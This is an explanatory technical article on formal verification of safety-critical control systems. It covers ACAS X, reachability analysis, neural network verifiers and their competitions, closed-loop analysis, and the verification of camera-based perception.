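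For a pilot who reacts after 3 s, the comparison produced about 15.2 billion counterexamples, or 2.3% of the table. In each one, the table's advice failed the condition although some other advice would have satisfied it. The remaining 97.7% includes entries with safe advice and entries for which no advice was provably safe. The researchers don't give separate figures for these two groups, so the study doesn't show how much of the table is safe.

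If the pilot reacts immediately, the share of counterexamples is slightly higher, at 2.4%. A delay probably leaves more situations in which no advice works, and these don't count as counterexamples, so the lower share with a delay doesn't mean that slow pilots are safer.

In one counterexample, two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second. The intruder is 1,200 feet higher and descending at 3,000 feet per minute, while the lower aircraft is climbing at the same rate. Without any advice, they would reach the same height after 12 s, while still 1,840 feet apart horizontally, and would be about 1,000 feet apart vertically when they passed each other. But ACAS X tells the lower aircraft's pilot not to climb. That aircraft levels off, and the intruder descends into it about 20 s later. The researchers traced the error mainly to an inaccurate estimate of when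 the aircraft would pass each other, and the developers began improving that part of the system.

Other counterexamples are less serious. In one, ACAS X gives no advice while the intruder is 1,000 feet above and 150 feet away horizontally. If the pilot climbs for a second before receiving an instruction to descend, the aircraft later come within 99.84 feet vertically and 484 feet horizontally, which only just meets the definition of a collision.

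Many of the 15.2 billion may be false alarms, because the model requires each piece of advice to be safe if the pilot follows it forever, whereas the real system can correct itself a few seconds later. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, 2016) therefore added a weaker condition, which accepts the first advice if a later correction can still prevent a collision. They proved that this condition is also sufficient. They ran the comparison again with 16 combinations of delays and accelerations, including a pilot delay of 5 s, which the 2015 comparison omitted, although its model allows it.

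Neither comparison proves that ACAS X is safe, even under the four assumptions. In flight, the system interpolates between table entries, and the advice it selects can differ from the advice at all the surrounding entries. The 2016 paper calls its comparison a thorough test of the table rather than a verification. The comparison also leaves out the adjustments that ACAS X makes during flight, for example when the aircraft is near the ground.

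Later researchers relaxed the assumption that the intruder flies straight. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) models the encounter as a game in which the intruder makes its own decisions. Engineers have compressed the lookup table of ACAS Xu, a related system for drones, into neural networks, which need other verification methods.

### Reachability analysis

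Reachability analysis requires less insight from the user, because the tool doesn't need an invariant. Given the equations, the decision rule and the ranges to cover, the tool proceeds as follows:

1. Enclose all the starting states in a simple shape, such as a box.
2. Compute a new shape that contains every state the system can reach during the next short time step, including the moments in between.
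3. Check whether this shape overlaps the unsafe states.
4. Continue from the end of the step, until the time limit.

If there is never an overlap, the system is safe up to the time limit. If one of the shapes lies entirely inside an earlier one, the result may hold for unlimited time, because the system can only repeat what the tool has already covered.

The shapes usually contain some states that the system can't reach. This over-approximation keeps the method sound, but it can cause false alarms. Suppose the cart is braking from 2.1 m/s at 1 m/s² and a pallet is 2.25 m away. The cart stops after 2.205 m, with 4.5 cm to spare. A crude tool might use time steps of 0.1 s and assume that the cart moves throughout each step at the speed it had when the step began. It would calculate a stopping distance of 2.31 m and report a possible collision. With steps of 0.01 s, it would get 2.22 m and prove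 the cart safe, but it would need ten times as many steps.

Shorter steps don't always help, because the shape used to enclose the states can also add error. For example, if a square set of states rotates by 45° per step and the tool encloses it in an upright square after every step, the sides grow by a factor of 1.41 each time. After a full turn, the real set is back where it started, but the computed one is 16 times as wide. Many tools therefore use zonotopes, which are symmetrical shapes with parallel opposite faces. A rotated zonotope is still a zonotope, so the tool doesn't have to enlarge it.

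Discrete decisions cause another difficulty. If the computed gap ranges from 2.3 to 2.5 m, the cart must brake in some of these states and may accelerate in others, so the tool has to split the set and follow both parts. Ten such decisions in a row could produce 1,024 sets. Merging some of them saves time but adds more unreachable states.

After an alarm, the user can try shorter steps, a more precise shape or a smaller range of starting states. A simulation that starts inside the range and reaches the overlap would show that the danger is real. If simulations find no such case, the danger may still be real, or the alarm may be false.

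With theorem proving, one proof about the cart covers all values of A, b and T. Reachability analysis is more convenient for a particular manoeuvre with known numbers, especially if the equations are too complicated for anyone to guess an invariant.

### What the tools can handle

The ARCH competition, an annual comparison of tools for hybrid systems, shows how well both methods work on shared problems. Mitsch, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give these results for KeYmaera X:

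| Kind of problem | Problems | Proved automatically | Proved with hints, such as invariants | Proved with scripts written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small hybrid systems | 61 | 50 | 49 | 60 |
| Nonlinear motion without decisions | 141 | 85 | 56 | 101 |
| Hybrid games | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Larger case studies | 8 | 5 | 5 | 8 |

KeYmaera X automatically solved 85 of the 141 nonlinear motion problems, up from 59 in 2025, with a limit of 60 s per problem. With hints, it solved 56, down from 96, but only because a change in its interface means it no longer switches to full automation when a user's hint fails. HHLPy, another theorem prover, solved 103 of the same problems when users supplied the invariants and proof rules. For most of the others, its users had not found a suitable invariant.

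The larger case studies concern train control, aircraft collision avoidance and robots that avoid obstacles. KeYmaera X checked every scripted proof in about 31 s or less. These times exclude the work of writing the scripts, which can be most of the effort. In the 2016 study of ACAS X, the main effort went into simplifying arithmetic with 18 variables.

Reachability tools were entered in two other categories. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) on linear dynamics covers CORA and JuliaReach, which were tried on eight problems. In a linear system, each variable changes at a rate that is a weighted sum of the variables and inputs. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) on nonlinear dynamics covers six tools on seven problems: Ariadne, CORA, DynIbex, JuliaReach, KeYmaera X and PRoTECT, which searches for barrier certificates. Only two of the seven problems involve discrete changes. Neither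 report ranks the tools.

Tools can handle much larger models when the dynamics are linear than when they are nonlinear. Linear problems in earlier editions included a model of part of the International Space Station with 270 variables, while one of the larger nonlinear problems, a model of a quadrotor (a drone with four propellers), had 12. The number of variables is only a rough guide to difficulty, since a wide range of starting states or frequent switching between modes can make even a small model hard to verify.

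## Verifying neural network controllers

The proofs about the cart's motion rely on a decision rule that a person wrote. A neural network that decides when to brake instead uses thousands of numerical weights adjusted during training. The network is still a mathematical function, so a tool can prove statements about it.

The usual problem consists of a network N, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. The tool has to show that N(x) is in Y for every x in X, or find an x in X for which it isn't. Suppose the cart's network reads the gap ahead and the speed, and outputs an acceleration. X could be every gap up to 2.41 m at a speed of 2 m/s, and Y every acceleration of zero or less. A proof would show that the network never speeds the cart up when the cart is moving at 2 m/s and a pallet is within 2.41 m.

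### Solvers, bounds and splitting

A network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the values from the previous layer and applies a simple function to the result. The most common function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is active if its sum is positive and inactive otherwise.

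Fixing which neurons are active reduces the whole network to a linear formula, which is easy to check. But 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of active and inactive neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case.

A network with two neurons is enough to compare the methods. Its output is

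y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1,

and the requirement is y ≤ 1.5. (The formula gives the absolute value of x, so y never exceeds 1.)

A solver looks for a counterexample, which here is an x in the range with y > 1.5. If only the first neuron is active, y = x, which is at most 1. If only the second is active, y = −x, which is also at most 1. If neither is active, x and y are both 0. The two neurons can't both be active, so no counterexample exists and the requirement holds.

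Checking every case this way quickly becomes impossible as networks grow. Reluplex avoids checking most cases by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It lets neurons temporarily violate the ReLU rule, repairs the violations one at a time, and splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only when necessary.

Bound propagation computes a range for each neuron, layer by layer. In the example, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is sound, but it doesn't prove y ≤ 1.5, because the calculation allows both neurons to output 1 at once, although no single x makes them do so.

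Branch and bound divides the problem into parts and computes bounds for each. For x between 0 and 1, the second neuron outputs 0, and for x between −1 and 0, the first neuron does. In both cases y is at most 1, so the requirement holds. If the bounds for a part don't prove the requirement, the tool can divide that part again or search it for a counterexample. It can split the range of an input, as here, or split on whether a particular neuron is active.

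A tool can reduce the need for splitting by bounding each neuron with straight lines instead of a fixed range. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Adding the bounds for ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), which are (x + 1)/2 and (−x + 1)/2, gives y ≤ 1 because x cancels out. Bounds are rarely this tight in larger networks. The line is 0.5 above ReLU at z = 0, and such gaps add up over many neurons and layers, so tools usually need to split as well.

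### The ACAS Xu networks

Much of the research on these methods has used the neural networks that compress the lookup table of ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for drones. They take up about a thousandth of the table's space, as Bak and Tran (2022) explain in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. An early prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous instructions and nine values of the time until the aircraft are no longer separated vertically. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs:

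- the distance to the other aircraft
- the direction in which it lies
- its heading relative to the drone's
- the drone's speed
- the other aircraft's speed.

The five outputs are scores for continuing as before and for a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the option with the lowest score.

Before Reluplex, specialised tools could handle only very small networks, such as one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove several properties of the ACAS Xu networks, including that a network never advises continuing as before when the other aircraft is close enough and on a collision course. Their checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The standard benchmark now has ten properties. Four apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 checks.

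These checks are now routine. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools with a limit of 116 seconds per check. α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck solved all 186 checks. PyRAT took less than 3 seconds for each of the first 45, not counting start-up time.

A property counts as solved when a tool either proves it or finds a counterexample. The three tools proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47, so a quarter of the statements about the prototype are false.

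The results also suggest how much splitting matters. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, looks for counterexamples and then propagates linear bounds without splitting. It proved only 54 of the 139 true properties.

### Larger networks

The competition's main track had 3,373 checks in 24 categories. The table shows the results for seven of the tools.

| Tool | ACAS Xu checks solved, of 186 | All checks solved, of 3,373 | Answers counted as wrong |
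|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 186 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 186 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 186 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 183 | 2,637 | 94 |
| CORA | 184 | 1,776 | 1 |
| SuperSimple | 92 | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 183 | 1,378 | 58 |

The overall totals partly reflect how many categories each team entered. α,β-CROWN won, solving 94% of the checks. It runs on graphics processors and combines linear bounds with branch and bound. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN also won in 2025. Two researchers created the second-place tool, Vibecheck, in two months with the AI programming assistant Claude Code.

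The largest network in the competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet16, but each covers only small changes to one image, a tiny part of the possible inputs. ACAS Xu properties can cover a wide range of encounters.

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. In one category, which tests a drone controller with 275 weights, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 checks, but no other tool solved more than nine. In a category of traffic-sign classifiers, the tools found counterexamples in up to 36 of 45 checks but proved no properties.

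Verification can time out even on networks trained to be easy to verify. Before the competition, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained for provable robustness, meaning that small changes to the pixels provably leave the label unchanged. Each network was tested on 10,000 images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks (5%), and on 14% of the tasks for one network.

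Most of the other failures to certify an image were unrelated to time. The classifier with the best certified accuracy labelled 84% of the images correctly, but α,β-CROWN proved the correct label robust for 66%. The competition used 60 of these tasks, including some that had timed out, and α,β-CROWN solved 38.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. For most checks, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a false proof can go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. VNN-COMP, the neural network verification competition, gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one.

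Two categories test whether the verifiers' answers are correct. For SAT ReLU, Manino generated 100 logical formulas, half of them solvable, and turned each into a network that produces a certain output only if the formula is solvable, so the right answer is known for every network. Four tools got all 100 right, while SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers and CORA gave one. SoundnessBench contains networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples that the usual search methods tend to miss. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers there and α,β-CROWN gave one.

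The competition counts invalid or missing counterexamples as wrong answers, although they are less dangerous than false proofs. The newcomer Agate had 955 wrong answers, and its developer reports that a late bug in the code for processing counterexamples made its counterexamples invalid.

A tool can give a correct answer without proving it. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for extreme values, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". On ACAS Xu, it got full credit for 115 properties that it reported as true, because the answers were right. In the ViT category of image classifiers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 checks, while α,β-CROWN managed 123. The organisers of that category had removed most of the cases with known counterexamples, so the category would be unlikely to expose a false proof,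 though ACT may simply be better at these networks. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

A subtler problem is that computers round most numbers to a limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic or a particular order of operations may prove a property that the network doesn't have on the machine where it runs.

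Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour accordingly. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. A network is unlikely to contain such a mechanism by accident, but a malicious supplier could insert one.

The competition changed its rules on rounding in 2026. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could report a counterexample slightly outside X, and both could count as correct. The input must now lie exactly within X, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of the software. If the output falls short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't be used against a tool that reported a proof. The organisers acknowledge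 that borderline cases still depend on how their reference software rounds.

### From the network to the vehicle

A proof about the network alone does not show that the vehicle is safe. Suppose the cart's network outputs zero acceleration for every input. The network satisfies the requirement at the start of this section because it never speeds the cart up near a pallet, but the cart keeps moving at 2 m/s until it hits a pallet.

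The ACAS Xu properties have the same limitation. One of them requires a turn whenever the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. A network could satisfy this by commanding a left turn one second and a right turn the next, so that the drone weaves along almost its original path. The property constrains each output separately, but avoiding a collision depends on a series of commands and on how the aircraft responds to them. Proving that the drone avoids a collision therefore requires a model of the closed loop, which consists of the controller, the machine it steers and the surroundings.

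Bak and Tran analysed ACAS Xu in this way, under favourable assumptions. The other aircraft flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the drone follows each instruction exactly and at once. They worked backwards from collisions:

1. Divide all the states in which the aircraft are dangerously close into small sets.
2. For each set, compute every state from which the drone could have arrived one second later.
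3. Round those states to a grid and run the networks on the grid points, to see whether they really give the instruction that leads there.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's operating range.

If the search reaches that distance, the system with rounded inputs can go from a normal starting point to a collision. The rounding may have caused the collision, so Bak and Tran refined the grid until they found collisions with the original networks too. They could prove the rounded system safe only by restricting the drone's speed further. Their analysis checks for collisions once a second, so the proof does not cover the moments in between, but this does not affect the collisions they found.

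This method runs the networks instead of analysing their neurons, so it works for any type or size of network. It is practical only for controllers with few inputs, because the number of grid points grows rapidly with each added input.

### Why errors build up over time

Most tools work forwards, using the reachability analysis described for the cart's motion. Let f(x, u) be the next state given the current state x and a command u, and let π(x) be the network's command. The closed loop's next state is then g(x) = f(x, π(x)). *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that a tool can bound g the same way it bounds a network, and repeat this for each time step.

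Small errors can grow quickly in this process. Suppose a cart is up to 10 cm to either side of the aisle's centre line, and at each decision a network corrects half of the offset. After ten decisions, the true offset is at most 0.1 mm. But if the tool computes the range of corrections separately, as −5 to 5 cm, and adds it to the range of offsets, it has to allow for a cart 10 cm to the right moving another 5 cm to the right. The computed range then grows to 15 cm on either side after one decision and 5.8 m after ten.

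Tools avoid this by tracking which command belongs to which state. CROWN-Reach, for example, bounds the network's output by linear functions of the state and combines these bounds with polynomial descriptions of the motion. For the cart's simple correction rule, this would give the exact answer.

With a real network, some error remains at every step, so the network's next command depends on a set that is already too large. The shapes that enclose the sets add more error, as with the rotating square. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that simply connecting a network tool to a motion tool often made errors compound rapidly.

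One remedy is to split the starting set and analyse the parts separately, which takes more computation. Another is to combine forward analysis with backward analysis from a target set. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) does this and reports improved performance. Backward analysis is difficult because the tool has to find all the inputs that could have produced a given command, and nonlinear motion makes this harder.

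### Results for closed loops

The 2026 ARCH competition, with results published in July, had a category for vehicles and machines controlled by neural networks. Another *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes this category. Four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax, attempted 12 problems. The table leaves out immrax, which models the network as reacting continuously instead of at fixed intervals and so analyses different systems.

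| System | State variables | Time covered | Network decisions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 50 | All three tools proved it |
| Cart on a spring, three controllers | 4 | 5 or 20 s | 10 or 20 | All three proved it |
| Simple car model | 4 | 10 s | 50 | All three proved it |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 3, plus the previous instruction | 10 s | 10 | Proofs for slow descents, counterexamples for fast ones |
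| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | 20 | All three proved it |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | 1 s | 20 | CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved it |
| Double pendulum, second controller | 4 | 0.4 s | 20 | All three found a counterexample |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | 20 | All three found a counterexample |
| Rotation of a rigid body | 6 | 3 s | 30 | All three proved it |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 50 | CORA and CROWN-Reach proved it |
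| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 6 s | 30 | CORA and CROWN-Reach proved it for both controllers, JuliaReach for one |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | 40 | No tool had an answer |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | 500 | CORA proved it for a smaller starting set |

These networks have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, making them far smaller than the largest networks that tools can check in isolation. The results have also changed little since 2025, when five tools attempted the same 12 problems (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). The main improvement is JuliaReach's speed. It now takes 14 minutes on the first double pendulum, down from 40.

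The choice of tool can matter as much as the problem. CORA proved the quadrotor's requirement in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only after the range of each of the six uncertain variables was cut to a hundredth of its size, leaving a trillionth of the original volume.

The pole on a cart is difficult to verify mainly because the network makes a decision every 0.02 s, so errors can build up over 500 decisions. CORA's proof covers 40% of the starting range in each of the four variables, or about 2.6% of the volume of possible starting states.

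Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures on spacecraft docking to its nonlinear requirement, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. The small safety margin probably contributes. In the worst allowed starting state, the speed is 0.396 m/s and the limit is 0.403 m/s, so even slightly overestimating the speed produces a false alarm. JuliaReach proved the requirement after halving the range of starting velocities. CORA's computed set grew uncontrollably even though its simulations looked stable.

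The way a controller is trained can make it much easier to verify. For the robot that avoids an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained in the ordinary way, on single states, and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of possible states.

Verification results also depend on details of the model. On the single pendulum, immrax found a counterexample where the other tools found proofs, because a network that reacts continuously moves the pendulum differently from one that updates its command every 0.05 s.

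In the collision avoidance problem, a counterexample isn't necessarily a near-collision. The aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for the first ten seconds, but even then they are still 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation. The proofs are also limited, because the pilot may respond to an instruction with any of several accelerations, but the tools consider only the middle one or the one that brings the aircraft closest together at each step.

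### Proving a single step

A tool can avoid the build-up of errors if somebody supplies an invariant. The earlier proof shows that the cart never hits a stationary pallet if it brakes fully whenever the gap is too small for its speed. To apply this result to a network, a tool has to check that the network commands braking of at least 1 m/s² for every such combination of gap and speed, and never commands more than the maximum acceleration. Both are properties of the network alone, and together with the earlier proof they establish safety for unlimited time.

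For more complicated systems, researchers can train a second network to serve as the invariant. They combine it with the controller and the equations of motion into one network, and an ordinary network verifier checks whether any step leads out of the safe set. VNN-COMP 2026 included 12 checks of this kind, for systems with two to six state variables. Three tools each solved all 12, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six.

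The category with the 275-weight drone controller uses a similar idea to prove stability. The tools check a Lyapunov function, a quantity that must keep decreasing as the drone settles into the desired state. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved 68 of the 80 properties and found counterexamples to the other 12. But these checks model the drone's motion with another small network, trained to approximate the equations of a drone moving in two dimensions. To apply the proofs to the original equations, someone would also have to bound the approximation error.

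## Specifying what cameras see and what people do

The cart's scanner measures distance, and an engineer can state the range of distances a proof has to cover. If a camera replaces the scanner, the requirement becomes "for every image that contains a pedestrian, brake", and a tool can check it only if somebody defines that set of images. Nobody has a formula for that set. Even at 8 by 16 pixels, with 256 shades of grey per pixel, there are about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ possible images, nearly all of which look like noise. A second neural network could pick out the images with pedestrians, but somebody would have to verify that network too.

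People cause a similar difficulty. The cart's equations of motion limit where it can be in two seconds, but no equation determines whether a worker will step into the aisle. In both cases, researchers substitute a mathematical model for the real thing, and the proof covers only that model.

### Small changes to one image

The simplest replacement for a camera model is a real image in which every pixel may change by a small amount. The verifier proves that the network's output stays the same, or nearly the same, for every combination of these changes. Many of the image categories in the neural network competition work this way.

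Such a proof covers slight sensor noise but not most changes in the scene. If a white line on dark asphalt shifts by one pixel, some pixels turn from black to white, so a proof for changes of up to 5% per pixel no longer applies. The proof also holds only for images close to the ones somebody selected.

*VeriX* (2022) applies changes of 5% to the images a network uses to estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway, and suggests that modest changes, for example in brightness, would not compromise taxiing. However, the method varies only the pixels that do not explain the network's answer, whereas a passing cloud darkens the whole image.

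### Geometric camera models

A more realistic way to vary an image is to move the camera and use perspective to work out the new image. A point X metres to the side of a camera and Z metres ahead appears at a distance of fX/Z from the centre of the image, where f depends on the lens. If the camera moves forward t metres, that distance becomes fX/(Z − t). Engineers who know the position and colour of every visible point can therefore compute the image from any camera position, and a proof can cover a range of positions.

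Specifying what a camera sees works best for simple scenes. In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) describe the lack of a mathematical link between an aircraft's position and its camera image as a central challenge. For landing, they derive that link from the geometry of the runway and express it as a neural network. They then connect this network to the controller so that ordinary network verifiers can analyse the two together.

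Furnished rooms are harder. The MetaRoom dataset represents them as dense clouds of coloured points, with 20 kinds of object to recognise. Ladner and colleagues describe the 2026 competition's MetaRoom category, in which the verifier has to prove that a network still recognises the object after a tiny camera movement. Typical limits are a shift of 10⁻⁵ m along the camera's line of sight or a rotation of 0.00025°.

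A distance of 10⁻⁵ m is roughly a tenth of the thickness of a sheet of paper, and the cart travels that far in 5 microseconds. A proof for movements of up to 10⁻⁵ m in either direction covers 2 × 10⁻⁵ m, so verifying one metre of straight travel for one object under one lighting condition would take 50,000 proofs.

The ranges are probably so small because the edges of objects shift in the image as the camera advances, so a pixel can switch abruptly from the colour of a chair to the colour of the wall behind it. The benchmark gives the verifier only the lowest and highest value of each pixel during the movement, so the verifier has to allow for every pixel changing independently. Most of the resulting images could not come from any camera position, and their number grows with the size of the movement.

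A statistical method can cover much larger movements. In *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) add random noise to an image thousands of times and average the network's outputs. The averaged output changes only gradually as the image changes, so checks at closely spaced camera positions also cover the positions in between.

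The best version certifies the correct label for 40% of the test images for movements of up to 10 mm along the line of sight, and for 30% at 20 mm. A simpler version certifies 22% at 10 mm and 14% at 100 mm. The certified accuracy of about 80% in the paper's abstract is relative to a slower method, which itself certifies 49%. These results hold with high statistical confidence, not certainty, and they apply to the averaged classifier, which runs the network many times per image.

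The deterministic approach in *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* needs less computation than smoothing when the camera movements are small. Neither approach covers anything missing from the point cloud, such as a person walking past, a broken lamp or dirt on the lens. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no real-world validation.

### Generated images and the taxiing aircraft

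Researchers can also train a neural network to produce images instead of deriving them from geometry. The best-known example concerns an experimental Boeing system for keeping an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the system, in which a network called TaxiNet uses images from a camera on the aircraft to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the error in its heading. A conventional controller then steers.

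Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, verified a small network for this task. (This is Sydney Katz, whereas the Katz of Reluplex is Guy Katz.) They proceeded as follows:

1. They collected 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from the same 200 m of runway, and reduced each to 8 by 16 grey pixels.
2. They trained an image generator with four inputs. Two are the aircraft's sideways position and heading error. The other two have no fixed meaning, but are supposed to capture remaining variation, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view.
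3. They connected the generator to the network that steers the aircraft. The combined network turns four numbers into a steering command.
4. They divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells, computed the range of possible steering commands in each, and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next.

The third step makes the problem manageable by reducing the inputs from 128 pixels to four, which is no more than an ACAS Xu network has. Splitting each pixel's range in half would already produce 3 × 10³⁸ cells.

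The runway extends 10 m to either side of the centreline. Katz and colleagues proved that an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s stays on the runway wherever it starts across the runway's width, provided its initial heading error is reasonably small. If the initial error is at most 10°, the aircraft is near the centre after 16 s and remains there. The analysis is inconclusive for an aircraft that starts near the edge pointing outwards, which probably has no time to turn.

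All of this holds for the images the generator can produce. To check how well they represent the simulator's images, the researchers computed the distance from each training image to the nearest generated one. The largest difference for the generator they used was a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. But the generator had learned from the training images, so the distances don't show how well it covers new ones. A small distance also doesn't guarantee that the controller would steer the same way for both images.

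The researchers also had to decide what the environment included. The generator produced unrealistic images when its two extra inputs were near the limits of −1 and 1, so they restricted both to between −0.8 and 0.8. This barely affected the distances, but it means the proof covers a set of images that the researchers chose. They left other weather and times of day for later work.

The result is also weaker than what Boeing wanted. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), which tested Boeing's larger network in 30-second simulations, the main requirement was to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. An aircraft can stay on a 20 m wide runway and still violate that requirement by a large margin.

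### Emergency braking in 2026

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces the unexplained inputs with physical ones. Its image generator takes the vehicle's state and a few quantities such as the lighting, each with a stated range. An engineer can therefore see which conditions a proof covers, which is impossible if an input is just a number between −0.8 and 0.8.

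Their main test is a simulated car approaching a stationary obstacle. Twenty times per second, a network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel image, and a second network sets how hard the car brakes. A perfect sensor measures the car's speed. The researchers divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and ran simulations from each to look for a collision. If they found none, they tried to prove the cell safe, first by working forwards from the cell and then, if necessary, backwards from a collision.

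| Images | Analysis | Cells proved safe | Cells with a collision | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, from an older generator | Cai, Fan and Bak (2025) | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey, from the same generator | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, from the new generator | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The first two rows describe the same system, and only the analysis improved. Backward analysis settled 3,774 of the 6,536 safe cells. In the colour version, the researchers had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells.

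The number of cells with collisions doesn't measure how often perception fails, for two reasons. Even with the brakes fully on, the modelled car slows at only 7.93 m/s², so it needs about 25 m to stop from 20 m/s, and no camera could prevent a collision if the car starts closer than that. The researchers also mark a whole cell as unsafe if they find one collision in it.

For the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues also replaced the benchmark's original distance estimator with a simpler network that is easier to verify. In a separate comparison with a budget of about 10 GPU-hours, they proved 120 cells safe with the simpler network and 10 with a network of the original type and size. But the simpler network's average error was 0.38 m, against 0.17 m for the larger one, so choosing a network for ease of verification may make the car's distance estimates less accurate.

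The new generator reproduces unseen simulator images better than the older ones do. Its colour images score 0.82 for structural similarity, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.49 for the older colour generator, which has 130 times as many weights. This makes the results more informative, but the proof requires that, for every image the camera might deliver, the generator can produce either that image or one that leads to the same braking. Average similarity doesn't measure this. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee relates their generator to the camera, and they trained and tested it only on simulated images.

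### Bounds on the error

A verifier can avoid modeling images by assuming that the network's estimate is never wrong by more than a certain amount. The 5 cm allowance for the cart's scanner is an assumption of this kind. The proof then holds for any combination of camera and network whose error stays within the limit, including ones that engineers install later.

For the taxiing aircraft, such a limit follows from the requirement. The controller in the study by Katz and colleagues computes the steering angle by adding −0.74 times the estimated sideways position to −0.44 times the estimated heading error. If the network always places the aircraft 1.5 m too far to the left, the aircraft settles where the estimated position is zero. That is 1.5 m to the right of the centreline, the limit of Boeing's tolerance. A constant error must therefore be smaller than 1.5 m, and smaller still if the aircraft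 also swings from side to side.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) automates this reasoning for a simplified model of the TaxiNet system. It first assumes that the estimates can be arbitrarily wrong, then derives the conditions they must satisfy for the aircraft to remain safe.

The proof does not establish whether the real network satisfies those conditions. For some tasks, it is hard to define the limit. A distance estimate can be wrong by 5 cm, but a detector that misses a pedestrian outputs nothing, and no margin added to the stopping distance can compensate for the miss.

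### Error rates measured on data

Every camera network makes mistakes, so another option is to measure how often. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* treats the camera and TaxiNet together as a classifier that assigns the aircraft to one of a few zones. The researchers count how often the classifier mistakes each zone for each other zone on test images, and use these frequencies as probabilities in a Markov model. A probabilistic model checker can then compute the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

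*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses separate error rates for different environmental conditions and combines the results, because a single rate would not show the conditions where errors are common.

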